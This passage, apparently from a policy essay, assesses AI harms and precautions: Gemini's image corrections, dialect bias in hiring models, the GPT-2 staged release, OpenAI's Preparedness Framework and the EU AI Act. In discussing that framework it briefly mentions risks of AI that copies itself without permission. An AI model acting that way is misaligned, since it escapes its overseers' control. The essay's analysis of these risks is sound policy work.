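Gemini's pictures misrepresented history and offended people of several races, a representational harm caused by an attempt to prevent one. An ordinary bias test would have given Gemini a good score, because a varied set of people scores well on such tests. To catch the fault, Google's testers would have needed prompts for which varied pictures would be inaccurate, and they could have written those in an afternoon. The DALL·E 2 filter had already shown that a correction can create a new bias, so a forecaster in 2022 could have predicted the general problem, though probably not its form.

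Two years later, Balestri's pictures included almost no Black people, which is consistent with Google having retreated from its correction. But he tested a different model and treated it as a black box, so his results can't show why it defaults to white people so often.

### Did warnings keep discrimination small?

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar writes that discrimination by machine learning has done less harm than a reader of the research might have feared, largely because researchers warned about it, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. If he is right, the warnings helped prevent the harm they forecast, and critics would be wrong to call them exaggerated. But he gives no figures for the harm, or for what it would have been without the warnings.

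His premise doesn't hold everywhere. The Dutch tax authority selected childcare benefit claims for checks using a self-learning program that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The harm was large, though the program was not its only cause, since officials also applied harsh rules.

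Where the recorded harm does look small, at least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings prevented the harm | Less bias where people warned and tested, and fewer unfair decisions as a result | Good on bias, almost none on decisions |
| Warnings exaggerated the harm | Little harm even from systems that nobody tested or corrected | The Dutch case points the other way |
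| Nobody recorded the harm | Unfair decisions that come to light once courts or auditors see the records | Lawsuits are under way |
| The harm has yet to arrive | More harm as more employers adopt the tools | Too early to tell |

The best evidence that warnings change products comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to a third of the time. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji later retested those products, the companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates sharply. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found them wrong about darker-skinned women 31% and 23% of the time. Nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos products earlier, so they may have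 improved somewhat too, but publicity is the most natural explanation for the difference.

Törnberg's results allow a similar comparison inside each language model, between bias against Black-sounding names and bias against dialect. Researchers had warned about name bias for twenty years, and anyone can check a model for it. Few developers tested for dialect bias. The name bias has disappeared or reversed, but the dialect bias remains. Törnberg thinks developers concentrated on the bias that auditors could most easily see. If the warnings had been exaggerated from the start, the dialect bias should be small too, but it is ten times the size of the name bias. The companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm Törnberg's explanation, and names and dialect differ in other ways.

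These comparisons show that warnings changed what models produce. Lazar's claim is about people, and the evidence for it is much weaker. In one clear case, Amazon's engineers discovered that an experimental program for rating applicants marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and the company dropped it. Amazon said its recruiters had never relied on the program. Because the company's own engineers found the problem, it is hard to know how much credit outside researchers deserve.

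A better test would compare the decisions themselves. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, while New Jersey employers have not had to do them. Researchers could compare who got interviews in each place before and after the rule, at companies that use the same software. They would need records that employers seldom share. Some may emerge in court. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, though the ruling doesn't establish that they did.

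Until someone has such records, the response should be described as partly in time and the size of the harm as unknown. Lazar may well be right about names. Warnings about dialect came later and have so far changed much less.

### From a biased score to a rejected applicant

No court is known to use a language model to sentence murderers based on their tweets, so the bias in the death penalty result has not directly harmed anyone. The result shows what a model would do if someone used it that way. In hiring, the employer's choices determine whether a model's bias affects applicants.

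Two employers could use the same model, with the same measured biases, in different ways. One removes names from résumés before the model reads them, so a bias about names can't affect anybody. It uses the model's scores only to sort the pile, and a recruiter reads every application. The other has applicants chat with the model, uses it to compare the transcripts and shortlist 20 people out of 10,000, and rejects the rest automatically. Applicants usually write résumés in standard English but may well slip into dialect in a chat, and dialect is the marker that the model penalizes most.

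Comparing candidates side by side could increase a model's bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate matching tweets in African American and standard English for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the ratings for the two dialects was much larger when the models saw both versions together than when they rated each alone. Training the models to give matching tweets the same score reduced the gap for some traits, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparison. Most tests of hiring bias have a model judge one candidate at a time, so they may underestimate the bias when a model compares candidates for a shortlist.

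A small change in the setting can change how biased a model's output is. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once they added realistic details about the employer. The models then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. A developer can't run this test for every customer in advance, because the details that trigger the bias come from the customer. This is emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, and usually only the employer can measure it.

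A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one company, who can apply elsewhere, but if hundreds of companies use the same model, the same person may be rejected by all of them for the same reason. A gap of 2 points would harm only the few applicants who would get a different answer under the other name.

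## Acting on a forecast before the harm is certain

By the time a court rules that screening software is unfair, its users have already rejected applicants. Companies and legislators who want to prevent a harm have to act while it is only a possibility, and some of them will pay to prevent harms that would never have happened.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking, on a simple view, when

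$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $r$ is the share of the loss that the precaution would avoid, $L$ is the loss if the harm occurs and nobody has taken the precaution, and $C$ is the precaution's cost. The American judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether a company had been careless to leave a barge unattended.

Suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will use cloned voices to get into its telephone accounts next year and steal £50 million. A second identity check would prevent 40% of the loss and cost £1 million. Then

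$$0.1 \times 0.4 \times £50\text{ million} = £2\text{ million}$$

which is twice the cost, so the bank should add the check.

The bank doesn't need an exact probability, because the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. Experts would do better to ask how well the check works than to argue over whether the chance is 10% or 30%. If the check prevented only 10% of the loss, it would save £0.5 million on average, and the bank should look for something else.

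Nine times out of ten, the attack will not happen. If 100 banks in the same position each pay for the check, they spend £100 million in total. Criminals attack ten of them, and the check saves each of those ten £20 million, so the banks are £100 million better off overall. But the other 90 have paid for a check that stopped no attack, and a journalist could truthfully report that nine in ten of the warnings were false alarms. A false alarm therefore doesn't show that it was a mistake to issue the warning or to act on it.

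A warning can be reasonable even if the harm never happens, but this reasoning could excuse a forecaster who is always wrong, so the forecaster's whole record matters. If someone gives ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of harm, there is about a 35% chance that no harm happens, so that result is unremarkable. With 30 such warnings, the chance falls to about 4%, and if no harm happens, it is reasonable to suspect exaggeration. Nobody can apply this test to the early warnings about deepfakes, because the forecasters gave no probabilities.

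### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. If the bank could leave nine-tenths of the loss with its customers, its own expected saving would be only £0.2 million, and a bank that cared only about its profits would not add the check. Legislators can correct this by shifting the loss to the companies. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, which gives the companies a reason to prevent the fraud. Developers of image generators rarely pay for the harm done by fake nudes, so doing nothing is often more profitable for them unless a law or a lawsuit changes that.

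A girl whose classmates make a fake nude of her has a complaint whether or not the dollar value of her distress exceeds the cost of a filter. People who think she has a right not to be treated this way will want to ban the practice, and will use cost-benefit analysis only to choose how to enforce the ban.

The rule also assumes that the developer decides only once. In practice a developer can often wait, learn more and decide again, but only if the first step is reversible. A company that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't get them back once they are out. This is a reason to delay even when the simple sum comes out slightly against it, provided the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

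### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI followed roughly this reasoning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text-generating language model. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the delays gave researchers time to study risks and benefits as model size increased.

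In November OpenAI published what it and its partners had learned:

- **Credibility.** Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the model's text for credibility out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. The small last step made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version.
- **Propaganda.** Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists.
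- **Detection.** OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company did not consider accurate enough to use alone.
- **Misuse.** OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse".

A detector that catches 95% of AI-written posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are AI-written, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 95 AI posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

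In MIT Technology Review, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed research group whose members included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Other researchers argued that withholding GPT-2 had become pointless because others had replicated it. Two recent graduates of Brown University, for example, had published their own copy of the largest version in August. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a model without its help, and that larger models had appeared since the summer. It said it had kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a test case of a full staged release.

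The decision was based on a forecast, since nobody had yet done any harm with GPT-2. It is less clear that the delay prevented any. The copy had been available for more than two months without any apparent wave of abuse, most likely because GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth abusing. In the rule's terms, $p$ was low for that model, and $r$ was low too, since others could build it. But $C$ was also low, because the main downside was that outside researchers had to wait a few months. The decision was therefore defensible, even if it was not very useful against misuse.

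Staged release has become harder to carry out since then. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, notes that Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The company offered access on its own computers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

In December 2023 OpenAI, hoping to get ahead of growing threats, adopted the Preparedness Framework, a policy that committed it to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored above "medium" once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored "low" in three categories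 and just reached "medium" in persuasion.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaving three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be included. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning, and by looking for abuse after release.

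Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects much more strongly. It counts the inclusion of persuasion among the best things about the first version, and notes that OpenAI did not even keep it as a subject for research. It also argues more broadly, in discussing AI that copies itself without permission, that a company can't "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". This is a serious objection to requiring plausibility, because the people who judge whether a harm is plausible are the same people who failed to think of it.

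Later evidence supports each side on a different criterion. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues show that persuasion is measurable. But its effects were small in ordinary chatbot use and mostly faded, which counts against calling the harm "severe" or "irreversible". An election result would still stand, however, even if voters later changed their minds back.

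The larger difficulty is that a danger has to pass all five tests. Under the rule $p \times r \times L > C$, a very likely harm can justify a precaution even if it is gradual and familiar, but OpenAI's criteria exclude such a harm. The 2025 framework also defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fake nudes, cloned-voice fraud and biased hiring would all have trouble reaching that threshold, so a developer can follow such a framework fully and still not look for them. OpenAI put persuasion on its list because of a forecast, and took it off because it changed the criteria for the list, not because of any event.

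### "Reasonably foreseeable" risks in the EU's AI Act

The European Union made anticipating harms from AI a legal duty. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess credit.

Under *Article 9* of the Act, the provider of such a system (usually its developer) must:

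1. identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after the system is on sale
4. take measures against the risks, until what remains is "acceptable"

The provider must also test the system before selling it, against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. These are close to a resolution criterion for a forecast. The third step makes the provider look at what happened, which most frameworks for ethical foresight do not require. However, the provider doesn't have to score its earlier predictions.

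The term "reasonably foreseeable" does not specify how likely a misuse must be. A provider can't avoid its duties by refusing to think about misuse, because the test is what a reasonable provider would have foreseen, but two reasonable providers could disagree about a misuse with a 2% chance. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the duties to the severity and uncertainty of each risk, drawing partly on cost-benefit analysis. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information, but much of the bias in hiring depends on what the employer does with the system's scores.

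*Article 27* requires some users of these systems to describe, before first use, how and how often they will use the system, how humans will oversee it, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm those people could suffer, and what they will do if it occurs. They must send the results to a regulator. This is much like Brey's application level, but required by law. The duty applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject applicants is exempt.

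None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. Regulators were due to start enforcing most of them that August, but technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. So in July legislators adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the dates.

| Rule | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
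| Labeling of deepfakes; marking of output from new AI systems | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking of output from systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems for hiring, credit and similar uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
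| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement's effects will last longer than 16 months. Hiring software that is on the European market before December 2027 will stay outside the rules until its maker significantly changes the design. If public authorities use the software, it must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and put off redesigning them. This is the power problem in the Collingridge dilemma, and legislators openly accepted it, citing the cost to firms.

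The July law does help with testing for bias. European privacy law makes it hard to use data on race or health, which auditors need to compare groups. The amended Act allows more companies to process such data when detecting or correcting bias strictly requires it, though it doesn't oblige them to check for bias.

Forecasts and past cases both shaped these rules. By 2021 legislators knew about Amazon's abandoned recruiting program and the Dutch benefits scandal, so their rules on biased decisions were partly a response to events. They were early on generative AI, since more than a year before ChatGPT appeared the Commission's proposal included a requirement to disclose deepfakes.

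### Labels and hidden marks

The labeling rule took effect five years after that proposal. Under *Article 50*, providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize it. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is artificial, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine for companies as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Firms can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, according to a European Commission press release of July 2026.

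Developers can mark an image in two main ways. They can attach a signed record to the file that states which tool made it, but the record is lost if someone takes a screenshot. Or they can change the pixels slightly in a pattern that a detector recognizes, which usually survives a screenshot but not always heavy editing. Both methods avoid the problem with OpenAI's 2019 detector, because work made without AI seldom carries a mark by accident. But an unmarked image may still be AI-generated, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the code that adds the mark.

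So $r$ depends heavily on the harm. Marks could help a platform label a viral fake made with a popular commercial tool, such as the faked explosion near the Pentagon, but a foreign propaganda agency will use a model that leaves no mark. A pupil who makes a fake nude at home has no duty to label it, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. In the scenario study by Barnett and colleagues, labels made the stories about fake news seem less severe, but a language model had simulated the readers' reactions.

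Labels can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that carried none. If Europeans come to expect a label on every fake, they may be more likely to believe a fake without one. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with foreign interference and internal division. That seems right, and it suggests judging the rules by a modest standard, such as whether platforms catch more fakes than they did in 2025.

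### Risk assessments by the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act, another EU law (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022), requires websites and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to forecast their own harms. They must assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, including their severity and probability, every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then reduce the risks. Nineteen services published their first assessments in late 2024, and Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls them an important step toward transparency.

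Watolla (2026) explains in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* why the assessments are hard to use. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X on five, while Google uses no scale. Each company also decides for itself what severity includes. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at 5 before its safeguards and 2 after, and hate speech at 4 before and 2 after. The drop from 5 to 2 is Facebook's estimate of $r$, but it has no unit, so nobody can check it against the number of images that reached users.

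National regulators sit on a board that must report each year on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Watolla finds that the board's first report left out foreseeable risks, although the law covers them, and listed safeguards without judging whether they worked. She also notes that X emphasized that "bad actors" misuse all platforms, which shifts responsibility away from the design of its service.

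X had a duty to assess risks in advance, but its published assessments had not covered the Grok chatbot. On January 26, 2026, after Grok had posted millions of sexualized pictures, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The law gave regulators a ground for acting quickly, but they used it only after the scandal.

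The platform itself judges whether a new feature is likely to have a critical impact, so a company that doesn't foresee harm has no reason to run the assessment that might reveal it. Better enforcement may not solve this problem, but a regulator could list features that always require an assessment, such as any tool that edits photographs of real people.

### Laws that followed the harm

The United States has no federal law like these, and its main federal law on deepfakes came after years of harm. Chesney and Citron warned about fake sex videos in July 2018, when people were already making them, and that December Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes, which did not pass. Virginia and Texas acted sooner, both in 2019. Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate pictures without consent to cover fakes, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within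 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Virginia's legislators were responding to an existing harm, and that harm was the one that grew. Those in Texas were acting on a forecast, since no deepfake was known to have affected an election.

Congress acted after schoolgirls began to speak publicly. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and spread them on Snapchat. The images stayed up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Digital rights groups objected that people could get lawful material removed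 with false requests.

The warnings probably helped, because by 2024 legislators had definitions and draft bills to copy. But the warnings had been available for almost six years, and the victims' testimony is the more obvious cause of the timing. The Act also protects people only once a picture exists. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so this requirement was not yet in effect when Grok's users began undressing women in images.

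Governments reacted to the Grok scandal within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In Britain, Parliament had made it an offense in 2025 to create intimate images of an adult without consent, but ministers had not brought the offense into force. The scandal prompted them to announce in January 2026 that they would.

In the EU, the scandal seems to have led to a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on November 19, 2025 to simplify the Act, did not include one. Grok's pictures spread six weeks later, and by July the ban was in the final law. The European Parliament and Council give the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason.

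Although this ban came after the harm, it also applies to harm that can be foreseen. It covers apps built to undress people in pictures, and also any general image tool for which such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if its provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The provider must account for foreseeable ways around its safeguards and respond to reported misuse. A developer can no longer defend itself by saying it intended the tool for something else, and regulators can act before anyone is harmed.

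However, the definition covers only realistic pictures of sexual activity or of exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts. Legislators explicitly left out partly nude pictures in which those parts stay covered. Many of Grok's users had asked it to put women in bikinis, and a company could still offer that under the new ban.
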